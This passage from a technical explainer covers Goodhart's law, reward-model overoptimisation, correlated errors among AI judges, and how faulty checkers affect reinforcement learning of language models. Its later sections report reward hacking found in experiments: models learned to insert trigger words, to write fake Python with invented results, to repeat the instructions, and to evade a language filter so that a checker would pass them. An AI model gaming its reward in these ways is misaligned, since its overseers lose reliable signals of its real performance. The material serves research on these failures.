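The first factor is 4, because the broad peak has four times as much room. With T = 0.24 the ratio is about 1.75, so the product spends 64% of its time near the worse version. With a hundred times as many users per test, this share would fall to about 0.1%, if the loop ran long enough to cross between the peaks.

### What better measurement removes

More precise tests reduce all the shifts caused by noise, but they do not reduce an offset in the objective. The table shows how far the launch loop's average setting is from the true optimum in three of the examples as the number of users in each test grows.

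| Users per test, relative to the base example | Curvature four times as high on one side | Standard error twice as high on one side | Surrogate with μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

The first two shifts decline slowly because the curvature or the noise changes abruptly at the optimum. If the change were gradual, four times as many users would halve the shift. In these two examples, the share of time on each side doesn't depend on the number of users. With a hundred times as many users, the system with uneven noise still spends 59% of its time on the noisier side, but it stays closer to the optimum.

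Smaller steps have a similar effect to better measurement in gradient descent, but not in the launch loop, where the limiting distribution hardly depends on step size. A stricter threshold does help the launch loop. Raising c from 1.645 to 3 would reduce both shifts by about a fifth, but the loop would take much longer to settle.

A team using gradient descent can check for a shift caused by noise by changing the step size and seeing whether the long-run average moves. If the surrogate's optimum is at μ, runs with step sizes η and 2η average about μ + ηΔ and μ + 2ηΔ, where Δ is the shift per unit of step size. Doubling the first average and subtracting the second therefore gives an estimate closer to μ. This check cannot detect an offset between μ and the true optimum, because changing the step size does not change μ.

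## Goodhart's law: errors that stay fixed while the system selects on them

Each test in the launch loop has fresh noise, but the errors in other surrogates repeat. A *reward model* is a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers they would prefer. It normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so if it scores a confident but wrong answer two points too high, training will reinforce that answer whenever it appears.

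A *fixed error* is an error in an option's score that repeats every time that option is measured. Fixed errors can average to zero across options, so a reward model can be right on average over all answers. But an optimiser favours options with high scores, and each option's fixed error is a bias in its score.

If ten thousand answers are equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will be about 3.9 points too high. If each scoring produced a new error, the developers could reduce this excess to 0.39 by scoring every answer a hundred times and averaging the results, but averaging has no effect on fixed errors.

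*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures bias and noise in Fermi estimation, where a model makes rough guesses at unfamiliar quantities. Repeated guesses by one model varied almost independently around that model's average error on the question, so averaging them removes the variation. But different models had similar average errors on the same question. Over 105 pairs of models, the mean correlation was 0.83, or 0.60 to 0.69 using measures that are less sensitive to extreme questions. Averaging 14 or 15 models reduced the bias by at most 4%, whereas it would have reduced the bias almost fourfold if the models' errors had been independent.

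### Choosing the highest score

Suppose a system uses best-of-n sampling, where

score = true value + fixed error

If the true values and the errors are independent and normally distributed, and the errors average zero, then

expected true value = average + (score − average) × V/(V + E)

where V is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of the errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use this formula as a simple model of Goodhart's law. If the variances are equal, half of any unusually high score is error. This follows from symmetry, because the true value and the error contribute to the score in the same way.

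The table shows the result when both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Number of answers to choose from | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

This is the winner's curse again, except that scoring the winner a second time no longer reveals it. The winner is much worse than its score suggests, but it is still better than a winner chosen from fewer candidates, so harder selection helps.

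Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect *regressional Goodhart*. They consider it unavoidable, because selecting on any inexact metric also selects for the difference between the metric and the goal.

As selection gets stricter, the correlation between score and true value among the selected answers falls towards zero, even though their average true value keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this the benign case in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. A team that looked only at the correlation among its top candidates could wrongly conclude that further selection was useless.

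### When very large errors are not rare enough

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution, but under a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law, an error of 100 is almost as common as an error of 99.

Suppose a system accepts every answer whose score exceeds a threshold. The table shows the probability that a good answer, with a true value of 1, passes, divided by the probability that an ordinary answer, with a true value of 0, passes. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1. The exponential errors exceed x with probability e^(−x), and the power-law errors exceed x with probability 1/x³ for x above 1.

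| Threshold | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

With normal errors, the good answer's advantage keeps growing as the threshold rises. With exponential errors, the advantage stays the same. With power-law errors, it disappears, because almost every answer that passes a very high threshold does so through an enormous error, which good and ordinary answers are about equally likely to have.

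*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) proves a general version. Suppose the errors are independent of the true values and heavy-tailed, meaning that a very large sum of two errors nearly always comes from a single large one, and suppose very high true values are sufficiently rarer than very large errors. Then, as the threshold rises, the expected true value of the selected options returns to the average of all options. If the errors instead have tails lighter than any exponential and the true values have no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit.

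El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the true value of the selected options can return to average even when the metric looks nearly perfect. To illustrate their result, suppose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error exceeds x with probability (0.01/x)³ for x above 0.01. Score and true value then have a correlation above 0.999 across all options. Choosing at random gives an average true value of 0.5, and keeping the top 1% by score raises it to 0.99. But keeping only the top one in 20,000 gives 0.92, and keeping the top one in 2.7 million gives 0.67.

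The problem disappears if the true values have a heavier tail than the errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when both follow power laws and the true values have the heavier tail, the metric remains an excellent guide even under extreme selection. Errors that would ruin a metric for choosing among ordinary ideas may therefore be acceptable in one for finding rare, enormously valuable ideas.

Thomas and Kwa also show that when the errors are independent of the true values, selection is never worse on average than choosing at random, though heavy tails can cancel all of its benefit.

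### When errors depend on quality

In many real cases, it is implausible that a proxy's error is independent of true quality. A false proof can get a high score because its flaw is hard to spot, so its error is connected to its low quality. A proxy that works well on familiar options may also work badly on unfamiliar ones.

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption. If the true values and errors are jointly normal with covariance C, the expected true value of options that pass a high threshold is approximately

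threshold × (V + C)/(V + E + 2C)

They assume that the errors vary less than the true values. Under this assumption, selection always helps, but how much it helps depends on the covariance C between the errors and the true values. For example, when the true values have variance V = 4 and the errors have variance E = 1, the selected options have an average true value of 80% of the threshold if C is 0, about 71% if C is 1, and 100% if C is −1.

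The assumption matters, however. With V = 1, E = 4 and C = −1.5, the formula gives −25%, so harder selection makes the outcome worse. The error falls by 1.5 points for every extra point of true value, so worse options tend to score higher.

Heavy-tailed errors can do more damage when they depend on the true value. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, true values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and the largest errors occur mainly in options with the lowest true values. If the errors exceed x with probability 1/x², options that score above 20 have an average true value of about 0.0025. In this example, a lighter tail makes the average fall faster as the cutoff score rises, because an error of a given size then occurs at an even lower true value.

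That metric overrates poor options more than good ones on average, but correcting this bias would not be enough, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of a model's answers are good, with a true value of 1, and the checker scores them exactly. The rest are bad, with a true value of 0. The checker overrates one bad answer in a hundred by 9.9 and underrates the others by 0.1, so its errors average zero among good answers and among bad ones. If we keep the highest-scoring half of all answers, 99% of them are good, but if we keep only the top 0.5%, all of them are bad.

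El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case and prove that the expected true value falls without limit as selection gets stricter, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality. The worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors, so they increasingly dominate the highest scores.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender system that adjusts its content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever they have recently seen. The surrogate underestimates how quickly the tastes shift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, its correlation with true satisfaction was 0.8. The version with the highest measured satisfaction, 61,099, had a true satisfaction of 986, while the highest true satisfaction of any version was 56,539. Their satisfaction formula rises steeply when the content almost exactly matches the user's taste, which contributes to such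 large errors.

These examples answer the objection that the theory needs independence, but they do not show how often real metrics have such dangerous errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for measurements of how common heavy tails are in practice. They also leave open what happens when the goal and the errors are both heavy-tailed and depend on each other.

### When optimisation moves into unfamiliar territory

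So far, the options to select from have been fixed. Optimisation can also produce options unlike any that people used to check the surrogate. Manheim and Garrabrant call the resulting failure *extremal Goodhart* and describe two ways it can arise.

A surrogate may be a simplified formula that is accurate only within the range of the original data. In an example from Gao and colleagues, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length itself, and continue to do so when answers have become far too long. Alternatively, the relationship between the surrogate and the target may change at some boundary. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for.

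Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme has two further categories. In *causal Goodhart*, an intervention changes the relationship between the metric and the goal. For example, scores on two school tests may be correlated because both depend partly on general test-taking skill. If a teacher trains that skill in everyone, the correlation will probably weaken. In *adversarial Goodhart*, other agents with their own goals cause the failure, such as people who breed cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

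Karwowski and colleagues use geometry to explain how the true reward can start to fall during reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect reward. They describe an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving less weight to later actions. In a small environment, the possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces. The total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function has a direction in which reward increases fastest.

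A walk across a flat field with straight walls illustrates this. Suppose the true reward increases fastest to the north and the proxy to the north-east. A walker who follows the proxy gains 1 unit of proxy reward and 0.71 units of true reward per metre, until they meet a wall that runs roughly east-south-east, on a compass bearing of 120°. Following the wall in that direction still gains 0.26 units of proxy reward per metre, but now loses 0.5 units of true reward. The two reward functions haven't changed, but the wall blocks the directions that improve both.

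As the walk continues, each new wall forces another turn, and the proxy rises less per metre. The remaining directions are at wider and wider angles to the proxy, so they are more likely to point away from the true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to decide when to stop. Suppose the true direction is known to lie within an angle ψ of the proxy direction. If the walker is moving at an angle χ to the proxy, the true direction could be as much as χ + ψ away from the walker's. The true reward can fall only if this exceeds 90°. The rule is therefore to stop when

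proxy gain per metre < sin ψ × largest possible proxy gain per metre

With ψ = 45°, the limit is 0.71. The walker above would stop at the wall, where the gain drops to 0.26.

In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, this rule prevented every fall in true reward. But it is pessimistic, since it stops as soon as any reward function within the angle could decline. If the true reward had increased to the east instead of the north, the walker would have gained by continuing. On average, the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment.

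The rule also requires a reliable upper limit on the angle. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can know in advance where optimising a general-purpose AI system will turn harmful. The stopping rule doesn't refute this, because it assumes we already know how wrong the proxy can be. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expensive checks of the true reward, such as expert judgement. If the estimate is too small, the rule no longer guarantees protection.

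### When the proxy leaves something out

A proxy may also do harm because it omits things that matter. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the state of the world has several features, such as happiness and beauty, and more of any feature is better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one feature can increase only if another decreases. The proxy counts only some of the features.

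Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation reaches the proxy's maximum, every feature the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. If any were higher, the optimiser could still raise the proxy by moving resources from it to a feature the proxy includes.

In Neth's example, the true value is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and the available resources require

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

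The best possible state has x = y = 3.32 and a true value of 6.64. If the proxy counts only x, optimisation ends near x = 4.25 and y = 0, with a true value of 4.25. Suppose the world starts at x = y = 3, with a true value of 6. An optimiser that first uses up the spare resources raises x to 3.58 and the true value to 6.58. After that, it can raise x only by lowering y, and the true value falls to 4.25.

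However, if the world starts at x = y = 2, it has a value of 4 and ends slightly better off. Minimising the omitted features is therefore not always harmful. To show when it is, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require that, for any given level of true value, the feasible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set, ignoring any lower limits on the features. They prove that this condition holds exactly when optimising any such proxy can push the true value below any chosen level, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough.

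Neth argues that this condition is too weak, because the omitted feature may not be able to fall far enough. The example satisfies the condition, but optimisation from x = y = 2 still leads to an improvement. Neth also considers the condition too strong, because it excludes any true value with a lower limit. Rescaling x + y to lie between 0 and 1 makes the condition fail, even though the ranking of states is the same and the proxy still leads to the wrong state.

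Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that no best possible state has all the omitted features at their minimum, so maximising the proxy cannot lead to a best state. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and that every state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present, so maximising the proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now. In the example, Actual Balance holds when the system starts at x = y = 3 but not when it starts at x = y = 2.

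Neth's conditions fit the examples better, but Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. Under this condition, losing the omitted feature would be worse than the present, and by the earlier theorem, full optimisation will remove that feature. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether the omitted features compete for resources with the measured ones, and on whether anyone optimises hard enough to reach the end state. Neth acknowledges that the results concern only the long run and do not show when the harm begins.

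### The fall in language-model experiments

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the rise and fall of true reward in language models. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true objective. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling.

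They described the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n sampling,

true reward = d(A − Bd)

and for reinforcement learning,

true reward = d(A − B log d)

where A and B are constants that can differ between the two methods. The first formula peaks at d = A/(2B) and returns to the starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues fitted it to experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of B, so their true reward fell less. OpenAI reported that in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could usually reach a KL divergence of about 10 before the true objective began to decline.

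Independent normal errors cannot explain a fall, because the formula for them predicts that the true reward always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the lost part of the initial gain mostly to regressional Goodhart. They attribute the later fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, as answers become less like those the reward model learned from. This is an interpretation of the fitted curves, and heavy-tailed errors could also produce a fall.

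In their experiments, a KL penalty only made training stop sooner and did not improve the true reward available at a given distance d from the starting model. A better remedy may be to replace the reward model during training, using people's judgements of the latest answers, because each new reward model partly changes the errors that would otherwise stay fixed. They calculated, but did not test, that splitting the run into k rounds would raise the final true reward by Bd log k if d and the constants behaved the same way in each round.

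*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports similar curves for methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these results, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the true reward. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, concludes that the problem persists across reinforcement learning, direct methods and selection among finished answers.

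Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how the results depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If N is the number of comparisons, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log N, KL)

The best of m independent normal values exceeds the average by about √(2 log m). A KL divergence of K allows roughly as much selection as choosing the best of e^K answers, which gives a gain proportional to √K. But N comparisons contain information about at most 2N answers, which limits the gain to a multiple of √(log N). Beyond that point, moving further from the starting model brings no benefit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

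Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest model, √(log N) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward, log N explained 99.0%, and √N explained 80%, so this result hardly separates the first two.

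Under the rule, extra data helps very slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons doubles log N, which roughly doubles the KL divergence the data can support but increases √(log N) by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues also added random errors that changed about a third of the preference labels, and kept the same errors throughout training. The rule still explained about 95% of the variation. Although the errors were fixed, they were drawn separately for each comparison, so a reward model trained on more comparisons can average some of them out. The experiment does not cover people who consistently prefer the wrong type of answer. More comparisons from those people would repeat the error.

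### Averaging several reward models

Averaging the scores of several reward models should help if the models make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that averaging helped both in reinforcement learning and in choosing among finished answers. It worked better when the reward models were pretrained separately than when they differed only in the final stage of training. But language models still learned to exploit some errors, because every reward model in the group made them.

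The benefit depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula. If each of J models has an error variance of E and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then

variance of the average error = E × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

The part the models don't share shrinks as J grows, and the shared part approaches ρE. With ρ = 0.2, ten models reduce the typical error to 53% of one model's, and an unlimited number would reduce it only to 45%.

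Afrin and Shihab then consider a system that chooses the highest average score among K answers. If large errors are at least as rare as in a normal distribution, the average amount by which the score overstates the winner's quality, apart from any error common to all answers to the prompt, is at most

√(2v log K)

where v is the variance of the average error, or a somewhat larger bound if the errors are not normal. Adding models reduces v, but only down to the shared part, while log K keeps growing as the search gets larger.

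In practice, judges' errors are correlated enough for this to matter. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tests ten language models as judges of answers and finds that together they provide as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family or the prompt style did not eliminate the shared errors. A second copy of a judge, differing only in its random training seed, added about a tenth as much evidence as an independent judge would. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges provided as much evidence as about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

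Developers sometimes treat disagreement between reward models as a warning that a score is unreliable. Disagreement can reveal errors that the models do not share, but Afrin and Shihab prove that it cannot reveal the part of an error that they all share. If every model gives a certain type of wrong answer two extra points, the scores are exactly what they would be if those answers were two points better.

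Finding a shared error therefore requires outside evidence, such as an exact test of correctness or a careful human judgement. But if developers compare all the models with one noisy outside measure, its noise looks like an error that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures can remove this effect if the measures' errors are independent of each other and of the models' errors. They suggest combining very different sources, such as a program that checks answers and a separate judge, because two closely related language models would probably share some mistakes.

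## Random and systematic reward errors in the training of language models

When a program can check the answer, developers can do without a learned reward model and its fixed errors. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a checker compares a language model's answer to a maths problem with a reference answer, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. The reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 otherwise. But checkers also make errors. A checker that compares text may reject "0.5" because the reference answer is "1/2", and code can pass three tests but contain a bug that a fourth would reveal.

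Researchers can add a known error to a correct checker and see where training settles. These experiments test whether the difference between noise and bias matters as much for language models as it does in the launch loop.

Most RLVR methods are versions of an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Each training step has four parts:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, typically between 4 and 16.
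2. The checker scores each answer 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model to make answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

If two of eight answers pass, those two each have an advantage of about 1.7 and the other six each have about −0.6. If all eight pass or none do, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

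A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, and a *false negative* is a right answer that it rejects. The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of wrong answers that pass. The false-negative rate, FNR, is the share of right answers that fail. *Youden's index* combines them:

J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted = 1 − FNR − FPR

A perfect checker has J = 1 and a coin toss has J = 0. J is negative if wrong answers pass more often than right ones.

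### Random errors and the sign of J

A reward error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives an equation for training with such errors. Let p be the model's probability of answering a particular question wrongly. On average, a right answer earns J more reward than a wrong one. The algorithm divides rewards by their standard deviation, s, so the average advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/s.

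Training changes p through the log-odds of a wrong answer, z = log(p/(1 − p)). Each answer moves z by the step size η, times the answer's advantage, times the rate at which the logarithm of its probability changes with z. This rate is 1 − p for a wrong answer and −p for a right one. Wrong answers come up with probability p and right ones with probability 1 − p, so the average change in z per step is

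−η p(1 − p) J/s

A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Therefore

dp/dt = −η (J/s) [p(1 − p)]²

where s² = q(1 − q), and q = 1 − FNR − Jp is the share of answers that the checker accepts.

Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the outcome. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero, however bad the checker is. If J is zero, the share has no systematic trend, and if J is negative, it rises towards one. Random errors that leave J positive therefore resemble attenuation in the launch loop, because they change how fast training moves but not where it settles. For example, if the checker misjudges 20% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, J is 0.6, and a model that is right half the time improves at 60% of the speed it would with an error-free checker.

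Unlike the launch loop, this process can settle without continuing to fluctuate around its final position. As wrong answers become rare, the model's answers vary less, so both the random and the systematic movement die out.

The two kinds of error have very different effects late in training. Without false negatives, nearly all answers pass once the model is nearly always right. The standard deviation s then shrinks, which enlarges the advantages and partly makes up for the scarcity of wrong answers. The share of wrong answers falls as

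p ≈ 4/(η² J t²)

With false negatives, some right answers keep failing at random, so s stays well above zero and the decline is slower:

p ≈ √(FNR(1 − FNR))/(η J t)

Suppose a model starts with half its answers wrong. According to the equation, a checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers increases the number of steps needed to reach a 1% error rate by only about 6%, while one that rejects 10% of right answers roughly doubles it. To reach a 0.1% error rate, the model needs about 5.5 times as many steps with the second checker as with a correct one.

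The equation also implies that p stays at 1 if the model never answers a question correctly, because this kind of training can only reinforce answers that the model already produces.

### The coding experiment

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems. The model wrote eight answers to each problem. The researchers ran each answer against the problem's tests and then changed some rewards at random. Each run lasted 1,410 steps, and they repeated each setting five times. The table shows how many of 594 new problems the model solved at the first attempt.

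| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change agrees with the theory, but the noisier runs were still behind when training stopped. Rad and colleagues say that their results are consistent with all runs with a positive J ending in the same place, but that the runs were too short to prove it.

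At J = 0.3, false negatives did less damage than false positives. Rad and colleagues suggest that this supports their late decay rates, but those rates imply the opposite. The full equation explains the result better. Suppose the model got every problem wrong 87% of the time. A checker with only false negatives would then accept about 4% of answers, and one with only false positives about 74%. Rewards would vary less with the false negatives, so dividing by their standard deviation would enlarge the advantages more, and the model should improve more than twice as fast. In the actual runs, it gained 3.2 points with false negatives and 1.8 with false positives. False negatives would do more damage only once most answers were right, and these runs ended long before that.

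The theory is less accurate when J is negative. At J = −0.1, the same calculation predicts that the model would get worse at only about 7% of the rate at which clean training improves it, yet it lost almost all its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that the model may have started to write answers that exceeded the length limit. These earned no reward even if they were heading towards a correct solution, which would have made the effective J lower still.

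### Errors that follow a pattern

A *systematic* reward error depends on some property of the question or answer, whereas a random error has no such pattern for the model to learn. For example, if a checker accepts any answer that contains a certain word, the model can learn to use that word, which raises the false-positive rate.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic reward errors on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps. At each step, the model wrote four answers to each of 64 new questions. Before training, both models got roughly a fifth of their answers right. The table shows their accuracy on 500 test questions after training.

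| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random: accepts 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Random: accepts 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random: rejects 20% of right answers | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Random: rejects 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a certain formula bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers that don't use the bracket | 85.1% | 84.6% |
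| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 100% of the truth | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly slowed learning. A model can learn to avoid whatever makes the checker reject right answers. Egashira and colleagues tried a checker that rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive words that made the language detector fail. Both models then improved at arithmetic, after a long delay. A model can't get around a checker that rejects every answer in a subject, because it gets no signal about that subject.

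Systematic false positives did much more harm. When the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the correct one, by about step 50 nearly all of the model's wrong answers passed. Almost every answer in a group then earned the same reward, so the advantages were zero and learning stalled at a *plateau*.

The model trained with the word "Certainly" learned to open its answers with that word and then mostly reason correctly, so it also reached a plateau. Performance collapsed with the word "python", because the model learned to write what looked like a Python program, which it could not run, followed by an invented result.

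The difference in how reliably answers earn a reward helps explain the collapse. At the start, about one in five ordinary answers earns a reward, but an answer containing "python" always does. Training therefore favours answers containing the word, even if they are nearly always wrong. In a further experiment, the word earned a reward only some of the time. When it did so 80% of the time, Qwen's performance began to collapse but recovered after about step 100. When it did so half the time, neither model exploited it. This fits the explanation, since an ordinary answer becomes more likely to earn a reward once the model is right more often than the word is rewarded.

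The same patterns appeared with three different random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and in shorter runs with a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Which false positives do harm

Youden's index (J), measured before training, cannot predict these results. If a model rarely writes "python" at first, the checker makes few mistakes and J is close to 1. As the model learns to use the word, the false-positive rate rises towards 1 and J falls towards zero.

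Egashira and colleagues propose a measure called *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage of answers that contain a certain trigger, calculated using a correct checker. It is positive if answers with the trigger are right more often than other answers to the same questions.

They tested this measure on about sixty short phrases that the model already used in 5% to 15% of its answers, with a separate training run for each phrase. In each run, the checker accepted every answer that contained the phrase. The table shows four examples.

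| Phrase | Share of answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Right answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Falsely rewarding phrases associated with good answers led to a plateau, whether or not the phrases were common at the start, while rewarding phrases associated with bad answers caused a collapse if they were common. "Reason step by" was a common phrase that comes from the instructions, and the model learned to repeat the instructions instead of solving the problem. "Let me verify" was rarer, and the model stopped using it before the false reward could reinforce it.

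The same false positive can therefore be harmless for one model and disastrous for another. When Egashira and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned version of Qwen, the model never wrote "python", so the error had no effect. But accepting nearly right answers harmed this model more than the others. Its performance collapsed at most tolerances, probably because it could already get close to the correct answer and earned no extra reward for being exact.

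A smaller error can also do more damage than a larger one. Egashira and colleagues halved the tolerance of the checker that accepted answers close to the truth, so that one version accepted wrong answers only if they were too high and the other only if they were too low. Both versions accepted fewer wrong answers than the original but led to worse results, especially for OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that a one-sided error pushes the model towards overestimates or underestimates.

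An offset in the reward moves the optimum, whereas attenuation only weakens the signal. Suppose a model's answers scatter by a few per cent around some centre, and the checker accepts anything from the true value to 10% above it. The model's average reward is highest when its answers are centred about 5% too high. A checker that accepts anything within 10% of the true value on either side is less strict, but the best centre is still the true value.

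Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty checker with a correct one at regular intervals. When they did this at every tenth step, most of the runs that had plateaued were only delayed. This only slowed the collapse caused by "python", but using the correct checker at every second step prevented it. In most cases the model kept using the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted every answer and no longer influenced training, so the model learned from the steps with the correct checker.

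### When random errors lower the final result

In practice, random errors can affect where training ends as well as its speed, partly because developers stop training after a fixed number of steps. When Egashira and colleagues' checker rejected half of OLMo's right answers at random, the model finished 13.5 points lower than it did with a correct checker. The theory predicts that it would eventually catch up, but that may take more steps than the developer can run.

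A penalty for leaving the starting model can make the loss permanent. As explained earlier, such a penalty makes the optimal model multiply each answer's starting odds by an exponential of its reward. With random errors, the average rewards of right and wrong answers differ by J, so the odds of a wrong answer change by a factor of

exp(−J/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose half the starting model's answers are wrong and β = 0.2. The optimal model is wrong 0.7% of the time with a correct checker, but 4.7% of the time with J = 0.6. More training does not close this gap. GRPO rescales the rewards, so its exact figures differ, but Rad and colleagues show that its resting place also depends on J when there is a penalty.

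*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty checkers and describes an example in which El Mansouri and colleagues used both a fixed training budget and a penalty. Random errors lowered their models' scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. They had also switched off a common safeguard that limits how much one batch of answers can change the model. Restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points, so part of the loss may be due to its absence.

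Tolerance of random errors also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards for a random share of questions. With 40% reversed, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a set of maths problems still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, although the theory predicts slow improvement for that run because J was 0.4.

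It also matters whether errors affect all answers to a question together. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on simple Python problems, with 16 answers to each. In their main experiment, they chose a random share f of these groups at each step and reversed every test result in them. If an answer's correct advantage is A, its advantage is now −A with probability f and A otherwise, so on average it is

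(1 − 2f)A

The comparisons within a group either all stay intact or all reverse, and the average direction is correct as long as f is below one half.

Late in training, the model's programs passed 89.0% of the tests on new problems when the checker was correct. They passed 88.4% with 20% of groups reversed and 87.0% with 30% reversed, but only 80.6% with 40% reversed. Each setting had only three to six runs, and Plesner and colleagues stress that the data do not establish a safe level of error. At 20%, for example, the true loss could be as large as 2.9 points.

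Reversing the results for individual answers did more harm than reversing them for whole groups. With 10% of answers reversed, the best result was 86.4%, compared with 89.1% when 10% of groups were reversed and 90.0% without errors. Only two runs used individual reversals, but there is a plausible mathematical reason for the difference. Suppose all 16 answers in a group fail every test. Reversing the whole group makes all 16 pass, so they still have equal rewards and the model does not change. If each answer has a separate 10% chance of reversal, at least one wrong answer passes in about four out of five such groups, and training reinforces it.

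### Errors attached to particular questions

Many real errors each affect a single question. If the reference answer to a question is wrong, the checker always rejects the right answer and accepts that wrong one.

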